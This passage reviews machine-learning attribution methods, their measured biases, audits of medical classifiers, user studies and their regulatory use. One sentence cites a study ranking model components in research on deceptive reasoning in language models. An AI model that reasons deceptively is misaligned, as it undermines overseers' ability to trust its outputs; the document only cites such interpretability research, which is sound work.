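Liu and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients performs poorly for large language models. Their results support this for LLaMA but not in general. With zeros as the replacement, integrated gradients beat the plain gradient in five of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, including all four with Qwen. It ranked first among all the methods tested only for Gemma-3 4B on translation, and it lost that lead when a padding token replaced the zeros. Since zeros were also the method's baseline, the test with zeros may have shared its bias. Liu and colleagues also reduced each token's scores to one number, the length of the vector they form. This discards the signs, and the scores no longer add up to the change in output.

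Another approach is to train the model on inputs with missing tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a text generator trained to fill in tokens hidden by a special mask, with the share of hidden tokens varying from none to all. Its developers, at the company Guide Labs, claim that the model therefore learns to represent the mask as "no information at this position", so replacing a token with the mask produces an input like those used in training.

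This is plausible for removing whole tokens, but a straight path from the mask's embedding to a word's embedding would still pass through points that represent neither. It also doesn't help with the many generators that were trained only to predict the next token and have no mask.

### Estimating the effect of internal components

Researchers also use gradients to find which parts of a language model produce a behaviour. These parts are often single neurons or attention heads, which move information between tokens. *The Point of No Return* (2026) uses gradients to rank parts of a model in a study of deceptive reasoning. Researchers can check such results by intervening on the parts directly.

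The intervention, called activation patching, runs the model on one prompt but replaces one component's activation $a$ with its value $a'$ from a second prompt. For example, the first prompt might be "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", and the second the same text with the names swapped. If $M$ is the model's preference for "Mary", the component's effect is $\Delta=M(a')-M(a)$. This effect depends on the choice of second prompt, much as integrated gradients depends on its baseline.

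Patching every component is expensive. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in the model Chinchilla 70B, and each needs its own run. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass:

$$\hat\Delta=(a'-a)^{\top}\,\nabla_a M(a).$$

Kramár and colleagues found two reasons why this method can miss important components. One is saturation, which also affects plain gradients on inputs. A head's attention to a token levels off near 1. Suppose the attention weight is $1/(1+e^{-s})$ and patching lowers $s$ from 6 to 0. The weight falls by about 0.5, from 0.998 to 0.5, but the gradient at $s=6$ predicts a fall of only 0.015. To correct for this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network.

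The other reason is that a component's direct effect on the output can nearly cancel its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is $-0.9$, the total is 0.1. Overestimating the indirect effect by 10% gives $1-0.99=0.01$, a tenth of the true value. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time, compute an estimate for each blocked layer, and average the absolute values. This requires one backward pass per layer.

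### Measured errors

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching's estimates with real patching for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. The error was largest for recalling facts, at 42% or more in all five models tested on that task.

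They trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch. Expanding the effect one step further gives

$$\Delta-\hat\Delta=\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\text{remainder},\qquad \delta=a'-a,$$

where the Hessian $H$ holds the second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the activation. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone and almost uncorrelated with it. Adding the first term to the estimate corrects part of the error. One can also split the patch into five steps and correct each one. The table gives errors in percent.

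| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction worked well for names when it used several steps, but barely helped with facts. A single correction more than doubled the error for Pythia-410M on names because the patch was too large for the expansion to be accurate. In most of the smaller models, integrated gradients with ten steps was about as accurate as five corrected steps. The integration path in these experiments ran between two activations from real prompts, so the objection to a baseline of zeros is weaker.

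An error of this kind can change which components a researcher studies. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. Kramár and colleagues recommend patching the top-ranked components to verify them, but a check of the top 20 would have missed this head. Zhang and Wang propose flagging components for which the correction is large relative to the estimate. In Pythia-410M, this method caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and most of the flags were false alarms.

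Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that attribution patching's errors for many components have the same sign on a given prompt, and that a component's error tends to recur on other prompts for the same task. Averaging over prompts therefore doesn't remove this error, so it is bias and not just noise.

A recurring error can also be corrected. Researchers patched 256 components per layer in Gemma-2-9B, some chosen as a representative sample and the rest because they had the largest estimates. Shifting all the other estimates by the representative sample's median error lowered the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates. Shifting by the median error of the components with the largest estimates instead increased the error in eight of nine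 settings, because those components' errors aren't typical.

The same problem affected Zhang and colleagues' correction of average effects over many prompts. For factual recall, correcting with measurements from earlier prompts cut the error by 75% to 79% in two models. For names in Qwen2.5-7B, the correction raised the error by 52%. They attribute this increase to measuring mainly components with large estimates. Where the correction helped, they project that it saves computation only after 500 to 2,700 prompts. For shorter analyses, they found it better to patch the components with the largest estimates directly.

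## Audits and reviewer experiments that used attributions

Researchers can check an attribution patching estimate by patching the component itself. An auditor interpreting a highlighted region in an X-ray needs a similar check, because an attribution map can highlight a region for reasons largely unrelated to what the model learned. The audits and experiments below vary widely in how well they perform this check.

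### Shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers

In 2020, several research teams reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested whether such networks recognised the disease. They trained their own networks using the design choices from those reports.

The positive X-rays in the training data came from an online collection of 408 images, mostly taken from figures in scientific papers, and the negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis.

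The problem first appeared in an ordinary test, where the networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia. DeGrave and colleagues checked for harmless explanations by trying simpler networks and by counting as positive only the Valencia X-rays in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

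They then computed saliency maps with Expected Gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines:

$$\phi_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

The baselines $x'$ were COVID-negative X-rays from the training data ($D$), so the result did not depend on a single arbitrary image, such as a black one. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm, and the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side.

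These letters are conspicuous, and in the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, integrated gradients highlighted a conspicuous mark even in networks that had never seen it in training. The maps alone would therefore have been weak evidence that the model relied on the letters. DeGrave and colleagues also swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one. The first change would lower a prediction of 99.9% to 78%, and the second would raise a prediction of 0.1% to 99.9%.

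As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The reported p-values imply that no random swap lowered the first prediction as much as swapping the marker did, and that four raised the second prediction more. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they usually appear in the positive ones, raised the log odds by 6.57. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the networks responded to markers and positioning, but not how often either determined a diagnosis.

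A second check used generative networks that learned to make negative X-rays look positive and the reverse. The networks changed the side markers and image borders, as well as the brightness of the lungs, and the classifiers reliably changed their answers for the altered images. This check doesn't depend on the classifiers' gradients.

In the study by DeGrave and colleagues, researchers got useful ideas from the maps, but they already had a failed external test and a known flaw in the data, and they then tested the ideas by editing images. This evidence supports a narrower claim than the study's conclusion that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in hospitals. The markers are also visible in a simple average of the X-rays from each source, so someone could have suspected them without any attribution method. The study doesn't compare auditors with and without maps.

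Looking beyond external tests makes sense because networks could recognise the direction of the X-ray beam and the patient's sex in new hospitals as well as in the original ones. If either is related to the diagnosis in both places, a network that relies on it will pass an external test.

Some shortcuts also have no location for a saliency map to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to find them without attributions. It trains a model to respond to one suspected property, such as sharpness, and checks whether that model can tell the positive X-rays in a dataset from the negative ones. Sharpness and contrast each separated the two groups in COVIDx, an early public collection, but neither did in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method shows that a shortcut is available in the data, but not that a given classifier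 uses it. Still, it can find the kind of shortcut that saliency maps seem worst at revealing. In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues (2022), the maps did much worse with a blurred background than with a visible tag.

### Cases that nobody reports

The COVID-19 audit was published because someone suspected a fault, looked for it and found it. Errors that no one notices are not reported, so a collection of successful audits can't show how often attributions reveal errors.

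Published successes do not show how often attribution maps miss shortcuts or raise false alarms. Suppose that 100 classifiers rely on a shortcut, that maps raise suspicion about 20 of them, and that researchers confirm and publish 15 of those cases. Readers see the 15 successes but not the 80 classifiers for which the maps gave no useful warning. If the maps had also raised false alarms about 50 sound classifiers, readers would not see those either unless someone published them. Researchers can count both kinds of error in experiments with planted features, although these experiments are less realistic.

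A review can also exclude the model's errors by design. In *PulmoX-Net*, which presents a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians examined 100 Grad-CAM heat maps, all from correct predictions. They judged that 93% focused at least partly on the lungs or chest, and rated the maps' clinical plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average. Misplaced focus might matter most in the cases the review left out, where the model was wrong.

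Nine percent of the maps visibly highlighted artefacts. In these cases, the model may have made the right prediction for the wrong reason, or the map may have highlighted something the model didn't use. Removing the artefacts and running the model again would help to tell which.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that shortcut learning is not limited to COVID-19 models and proposes checking the data before training, rather than waiting until an attribution map looks suspicious. These checks can detect text or unusual positioning, but only if they measure those properties.

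### Maps and radiologists' markings

Another way to judge a medical saliency map is to check whether it highlights the region a radiologist would mark. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight methods this way on two conditions, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and pneumonia. They treated each pixel of a map as a prediction that the pixel lay inside the marked area, and scored these predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map.

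| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of the radiologists' markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained on the markings | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The third row uses the same map for every patient, and only XRAI did significantly better than it. XRAI builds on integrated gradients but scores whole regions. A map that looks reasonable to a doctor may therefore reflect little more than where the disease usually appears.

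The fourth row shows that a network trained to locate disease does so better than the saliency maps, as expected, because only its training included the markings. This is a good reason to use such a network to find the diseased area, but it doesn't show that the saliency maps misdescribe the classifier. Arun and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a collapsed lung by the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A correct map would highlight the tube and get a low score.

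They also randomised the network's weights, as in the earlier tests on photographs. A method passed if this changed its map more than switching to a different patient's X-ray would. Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. XRAI and integrated gradients failed on both. The method that best matched the radiologists therefore produced maps that stayed too similar after randomisation erased what the network had learned.

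Guided backpropagation passed both times, although it had hardly changed in the 2018 tests. Chest X-rays look alike, so maps for two patients may already be quite similar, which would make this version of the test easier to pass. (Julius Adebayo worked on both studies, so the difference is unlikely to come from a misunderstanding of the original test.)

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists marked ten kinds of finding in chest X-rays, and a separate group of radiologists marked the same images. The researchers measured how well the second group and the saliency methods matched the first group's markings. They used the overlap between two areas divided by their combined area, and the hit rate, which is the share of images where the brightest point of the map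 lies inside the marking.

Grad-CAM was generally the best method. Averaged over the ten findings, its overlap was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where its overlap was 76.2% lower. It tended to do worse when the abnormality was small, had a complex shape or appeared in several places, as one would expect from a coarse heat map. On two findings, its overlap was higher than the radiologists', by 56.1% for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid).

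The result for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, is harder to interpret. The network detected them accurately, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the map lay on the device in only 36% of images. The map may have been too coarse for a thin tube, or the network may have used other signs that a patient had a device. Saporta and colleagues say it is hard to know whether poor localisation comes from the model or from the saliency method.

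Editing the images, as DeGrave and colleagues did, would help to separate these explanations, and so would changing the model. *MedicalPatchNet* presents a patch-based classifier designed to be self-explaining and evaluates it with the same hit rate. Its AUROC on the ten findings was almost the same as a standard network's (0.907 compared with 0.908). If the map is part of the calculation that produces the prediction, a miss points to a problem with the model rather than with the attribution method.

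### Heat maps as an aid to diagnosis

An attribution map's bias or accuracy does not by itself determine whether it helps a doctor. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists examined 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM heat maps and then with them. With the maps, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, or from about 30 errors per 912 images to about one, and they read the images about 25% faster.

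However, the radiologists always saw the images without heat maps first, so they might have been faster and more accurate on the second reading because they already knew the images. A heat map also reveals something about the model's prediction, so part of the gain could have come from the prediction rather than the explanation. A fair test would vary the order and give some readers the prediction without the map. Arun and colleagues report that a study of diabetic eye disease by Rory Sayres and colleagues compared predictions with and without maps, and that the maps gave no improvement over the prediction alone.

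### Risk analysts and eight versions of SHAP

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, ran a more careful experiment on tabular data. The 37 participants completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on maternal health, credit, income and payment fraud. Only five participants were professional fraud analysts, although most of the others had some experience with machine learning.

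For each case, participants saw a model's risk score and a bar chart of the four features with the largest SHAP scores, along with short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". They decided whether the case was a risk, and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong and the explanation as clear or confusing. The researchers varied the version of SHAP at random and left out the explanation in a control condition. Besides the interventional and observational versions, they tested six others, which fill in missing features differently:

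- Two use a fixed baseline, of zeros or of average values.
- The uniform version draws values evenly from a fixed range.
- The separate version draws each feature from the data independently of the others.
- The counterfactual version uses values that would change the prediction, and the filtered version uses rows whose predictions fall in a chosen range.

The table gives odds ratios, with standard errors in brackets. A ratio of 1 means no difference from the control for accuracy and confidence, and no difference from the average over all explanations for clarity.

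| Version | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | 1.04 (0.20) | 1.20 (0.15) | 0.57 (0.06) |
| Baseline of averages | 1.05 (0.21) | 1.49 (0.19) | 1.17 (0.14) |
| Uniform | 0.84 (0.16) | 1.02 (0.13) | 0.79 (0.09) |
| Interventional | 0.76 (0.14) | 1.11 (0.14) | 1.18 (0.14) |
| Separate | 1.19 (0.23) | 1.20 (0.16) | 1.52 (0.19) |
| Observational | 0.99 (0.19) | 1.58 (0.20) | 1.23 (0.14) |
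| Counterfactual | 1.02 (0.20) | 1.55 (0.20) | 1.25 (0.16) |
| Filtered | 0.79 (0.15) | 1.30 (0.16) | 0.68 (0.08) |

None of the eight versions of the explanation reliably improved accuracy or shortened the slowest decisions. Three clearly raised confidence. If 40% of decisions had strong confidence without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would mean about 51% with one. The abstract's claim that explanations "consistently" raised confidence is too strong. All eight odds ratios for confidence are above 1, but four are too close to 1 to rule out chance, and the result for the filtered version would not stay statistically significant after correcting for testing eight versions.

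The experiment didn't find an improvement in accuracy, but its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. For the baseline of averages, the standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 0.71 to 1.55, which includes an effect as large as the measured effect on confidence (1.49).

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a warning sign. A direct test would measure whether participants followed wrong scores more often when they saw an explanation, which average accuracy doesn't show.

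The results are evidence against using people's impressions to choose an attribution method. Participants found the separate version clearest, though it can combine feature values that never occur together. The observational version raised confidence most, though it can give credit to features that the model ignores. Standard quality measures were no better for this purpose. Several, including a removal test and a measure of stability, had no positive association with clarity or confidence, and participants were less confident when an explanation concentrated on a few features.

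### When methods disagree

Practitioners often compare several methods but don't know what to do when the results differ, which limits the comparison's value as a check. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists in American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, but almost none compared the scores themselves.

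The researchers turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$ have in common:

$$\frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(E_a)\cap\mathrm{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}.$$

Rank agreement also requires each shared feature to have the same position in both lists. Agreement scores need to be compared with chance, because two random rankings of seven features have an average feature agreement of 0.71 on their top five.

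Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on models trained on criminal records, credit data, news text and photographs. For a neural network trained on the criminal records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. For the news text, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 in most cases. For photographs, the results depended on whether the features were regions or pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and SHAP, which scored regions, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels.

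On the criminal records, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The formulas explain much of this, because the first two methods describe slopes near the input, while the other two also depend on how far the input is from a reference.

Suppose a linear model multiplies age by 0.5 and the number of earlier offences by 2, and a defendant is 2 units above the baseline in age and 0.1 above it in offences. The gradients are 0.5 for age and 2 for offences, so offences rank first. The integrated gradients are 1 and 0.2, so age ranks first. Both rankings are correct, because gradients measure how sensitive the output is to each feature, while integrated gradients measure how much each feature contributes to the difference from the baseline output.

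In a second study, 25 people, about half of them from universities, looked at pairs of explanations for the criminal records model and said which they would rely on when the two disagreed. They chose SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared, and gradient times input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third whether the explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is dangerous in an audit, because someone who keeps the explanation that looks sensible will tend to discard the one that reveals an unexpected shortcut.

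The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of responses gave either an arbitrary rule for resolving disagreements or no rule. This figure comes from only 14 people, all of whom said they encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was. Measuring faithfulness seems the best of these approaches, although removal tests can share the bias of the method they evaluate.

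*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with the developer controlling how much. This could spare users some confusion, but it doesn't make the explanations correct, because methods that agree can share an error. It also removes disagreements that might have led someone to investigate.

### Language models

None of these audits and experiments examines a frontier language model, so they provide no evidence either way on whether gradient attributions have helped developers or outside evaluators find faults in one. The closest evidence comes from measurements of attribution patching, but these test how accurate the estimates are on short tasks such as recalling a fact, not whether an auditor who used them discovered a real problem.

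An earlier, smaller experiment suggests that attributions can help people find faults that can then be confirmed without them. In 2022, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues used word attributions to help people find changes to a text that would fool a language classifier. The search took a lot of human effort and stayed close to existing examples. But a text that fools the classifier reveals a real fault even if the attribution that led to it was wrong. Bias in the attributions can therefore waste time and leave faults undiscovered, but it can't produce a false finding.

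## Attributions as evidence for regulators and auditors

A misleading attribution usually wastes a developer's time, but it may lead a regulator to clear a model that discriminates or order a lender to repair one that doesn't. The official documents on this question are cautious about attributions but don't tell regulators to ignore them.

### Official assessments

In January 2025, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context*, a white paper written partly for experts implementing the EU's AI Act. The BSI considers explanation methods useful for research and for improving models, but questions whether they can be used securely and reliably in assessment procedures and consumer protection. According to a summary by the technology network Silicon Saxony (2025), two of the problems are that methods disagree with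 each other and that explanations can be manipulated.

Financial supervisors often face this problem because their rules already expect banks and insurers to understand their models. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) reviewed those rules in *Managing explanations*, written for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, though the views are their own. They list five limits of techniques such as SHAP and LIME. An explanation may not match what the model does, a small change in the input may alter the explanation drastically, and the explanation may not hold for a wider population. There is also no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct, and a misleading one can look plausible. They summarise research from 2018 to 2022 and don't identify which of these errors are systematic.

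Supervisors expect closer control of riskier models, and a model that is hard to explain counts as riskier, so the demand for explanations is greatest for the models that are hardest to explain.

Because one explanation method may give too little information about a complex model, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors require several, together with human oversight, monitoring and a way to halt the model quickly. They would also allow some models that fall slightly short of the standard for explanations but clearly outperform simpler ones. Using several methods helps only if they err in different ways, and impurity importance and SHAP sometimes err in the same way in deep forests.

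Guidance for insurance supervisors, summarised in the same paper, suggests that insurers could use complex systems if they also use tools such as Shapley values. In one example, an insurer tells a customer that her driving history had a 40% impact on her premium, her type of vehicle 30% and her location 20%. If vehicle type and location are correlated, the interventional and observational versions of SHAP will generally give different percentages, and the customer can't tell which version the insurer used.

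In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino tested how much correlation between features matters. (Their views are not necessarily the Bank's.) They generated two datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, mostly weakly, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

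Researchers trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network on each dataset, then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one feature. They repeated this 500 times and compared the rankings with the true coefficients for the top ten features. With independent features, the rank correlation was close to 1. With correlated features, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had a negative correlation. For scale, if the most important of ten features drops to last place and the others each move up one, the rank correlation is 0.45.

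Cickovic and Serafino conclude that attributions obscure what drives a model's behaviour. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because they compared the rankings with the rule that generated the data, not with what the fitted models had learned. Hooker and Mentch's theorem also implies that correlation can't directly explain a large error in the permutation ranking for the linear regression. Still, the result is a fair warning to the many users who take such rankings as a guide to what causes defaults or losses. Their post recommends grouping correlated features and testing how the output responds to hypothetical changes in the inputs.

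### Explanations under the EU AI Act

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organisation makes based on output from a high-risk system (current text published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk). The system must be listed in the Act's Annex III, in any category except critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

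Article 86 does not specify an explanation method or how accurate one must be. An attribution would also provide only part of the explanation the article requires. For example, a SHAP chart can describe how a credit score arose, but not whether the loan officer followed or overruled the score.

According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, and the exceptions to that date don't include Article 86. But an amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, which now apply only from 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses affected. The natural reading is that the right in Article 86 is formally in force from August 2026 but has little to apply to until December 2027, though a court might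 see it differently.

The right also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions, and lawyers have long disputed whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. If it does, the new right may add little but can still be useful, according to an opinion piece from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024) finds that different fields of law need explanations with different properties, and that current methods fall short, particularly on correctness.

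### When provider and examiner have opposed interests

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that such explanations can't serve the purposes the law sets for them. They analysed the GDPR and an early draft of the AI Act. That draft did not yet contain the right to explanation in Article 86, but most of their argument doesn't depend on the wording of either law.

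A refused applicant may want an explanation in order to contest the decision or do better next time, and a regulator may want one as grounds to trust the system. A false explanation serves none of these purposes. A developer debugging her own model has good reason to look for the most accurate explanation available, but a bank explaining a refusal has no incentive to reveal a fault, because it knows the applicant may use the explanation against it.

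This conflict does more harm if, as Bordt and colleagues argue, a complicated model's decisions have no single correct explanation that an examiner could demand. They trained a linear regression and a random forest on diabetes data. The two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP scores differed for a patient on whom they agreed. On breast cancer data, Bordt and colleagues found it hard to tell the SHAP scores of a classifier with 96% accuracy from those of a classifier trained on random labels. These individual examples show that the ambiguity exists, but not how common it is. A provider with several defensible explanations can pick the one that suits it, and an outsider will find that choice hard to challenge.

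Counterfactual explanations have the same problem. They state a change that would have reversed the decision, such as a higher income. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think they may suit ordinary customers better than technical explanations. In the German Credit data, which has 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a gradient boosting model also worked for a logistic regression.

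To check whether an explanation is related to the model at all, an examiner must be able to run the model on inputs of her choice. But then she can test the model for discrimination directly, which makes the provider's explanation redundant. With the source code and training data, she could rule out a faulty or manipulated calculation, but she still would not know which of several plausible explanations is correct.

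A specific enough question about a model has a correct answer, so the claim that no correct explanation exists is too broad. For example, two examiners can independently compute how much a given model's error rises when they shuffle income in a given dataset. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between methods to five choices: how a method represents a missing feature, what it compares the input with, the path between the two, how it alters the input, and what quantity it passes back through a network. They propose a ten-item checklist for studies to report such choices. A regulator could go further and prescribe them, leaving the provider fewer choices. The provider would still choose the model, though, and equally accurate models can have different attributions.

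The claim about redundancy is stronger, but it applies to explanations that the provider supplies. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation algorithms, as long as she designs and runs them herself. An examiner with hundreds of features to investigate also has to decide where to begin, and attributions can suggest where, as saliency maps did in the COVID-19 audit. Attributions used this way are worth keeping as one source among several if a direct test follows. The risk is that an auditor will take a low score as clearing a feature and see no reason to run the test that would expose the error.

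### Audit errors and checks

The table below lists findings that an auditor could wrongly reach. They are inferred from the proofs and experiments described earlier, not taken from documented errors in real audits. "Outputs" means that the auditor can run the model on chosen inputs.

| Bias | Wrong audit finding | Check that would catch it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance favours features with many values | A yes-or-no protected attribute plays a minor part | Switch the attribute in each row and compare predictions | Outputs |
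| Impurity importance and SHAP credit noise that deep trees have fitted | An ID number helps to predict the outcome | Retrain with a shuffled copy of the feature and compare the two scores | Training data |
| Ordinary permutation creates unrealistic rows | The model relies on a feature that hardly affects real cases | Change the feature only to values found in similar rows | Outputs, representative data |
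| Conditional permutation gives near-copies scores close to zero | The model ignores a sensitive feature | Shuffle the near-copies together | Outputs, representative data with outcomes |
| Plain gradients vanish where the output levels off | A feature played no part in a decision | Make a large change to the feature | Outputs |
| Integrated gradients gives zero to a feature at its baseline value | A dark patch of skin did not affect the diagnosis | Use a second baseline, or edit the patch | Weights and gradients for the first, outputs for the second |
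| Modified backpropagation partly reproduces the image | The network has learned to look at the right organ | Randomise the weights and compare the maps | Weights and gradients |
| Saliency maps highlight conspicuous marks | The network relies on a hospital tag | Remove the tag, and add it to other images | Outputs |
| Saliency maps can miss faint or widespread shortcuts | The network uses no shortcut | Test images from other sources, and vary sharpness and contrast | Outputs, new data |
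| Blanking out regions pushes predictions towards one class | The blanked region contained the evidence | Compare class shares for blanked and clean inputs, and try other replacements | Outputs |
| Suppressors get high scores | Age is itself associated with the disease | Compare age with the outcome directly | Data with outcomes |

The baseline error also occurs outside image models. Suppose a neural network for credit decisions has an input for applicants' group, coded 0 for one group and 1 for the other, and an analyst applies integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros. The group feature then gets an attribution of zero for everyone in the group coded 0, even if membership lowered all their credit scores.

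Some of these checks also have weaknesses. Switching one attribute can create the same kind of unrealistic row as shuffling it. The check for faint shortcuts is the least reliable, because the auditor must either guess which property to vary or find a new source of data without the same shortcut.

### A protected attribute in a credit forest

The following case is also an inference. It applies Li and Melikechi's theorem about noise in fully grown trees to invented numbers.

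A lender trains a random forest to reproduce the credit limits its staff set in the past. The forest has two inputs, income and a protected attribute that divides applicants into two groups of equal size. Staff gave one group limits €4,000 higher than the other at the same income. The effect of income on the limit follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of €1,500. The remaining variation is noise with a standard deviation of €3,000. Income, the attribute and the noise are independent of one another.

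In thousands of euros, the attribute moves the limit up or down by 2, so it contributes a variance of 4. Income contributes $1.5^2=2.25$, and the noise contributes $3^2=9$. The best single split on income would remove $2.25\cdot 2/\pi$, or about 1.4, which is less than the attribute's 4, so each tree splits on the attribute first. By the theorem, income's importance then includes all the noise variance, and in a large sample it is $2.25+9=11.25$.

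| Feature | Variance it explains | Share of explained variance | Impurity importance | Share of importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected attribute | 4 | 64% | 4 | 26% |
| Income | 2.25 | 36% | 11.25 | 74% |

The protected attribute is the main influence on credit limits and income is secondary, but an auditor who reads the last column would report the reverse.

To catch the error, she switches the attribute for each applicant in a sample, leaves income unchanged, and runs the forest again. The predicted limit changes by about €4,000 on average, though individual changes vary because the deep trees have also fitted noise. Permutation importance on new applicants would also correct the ranking, with scores of about 8 for the attribute and 4.5 for income. The lender could instead retrain with one of the corrections tested in simulations, but the new scores would apply to a new forest rather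 than the one that set the limits.

The exact shares depend on the theorem's conditions, which ordinary forests don't fully meet. The theorem covers a numerical outcome such as a credit limit but not a decision to accept or refuse. With several continuous features, each could receive so little of the noise that the attribute ranked first again, although the bias persisted in Li and Melikechi's simulations with many such features.

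The least realistic assumption is that income and the attribute are independent. If one group earns much less than the other, switching the attribute produces applicants whose incomes are rare in their new group, so the forest has little data on such cases. The auditor should then give more weight to results at income levels that are common in both groups. A gap of €4,000 would establish that the forest treats otherwise identical applicants differently, but not that doing so is unlawful.

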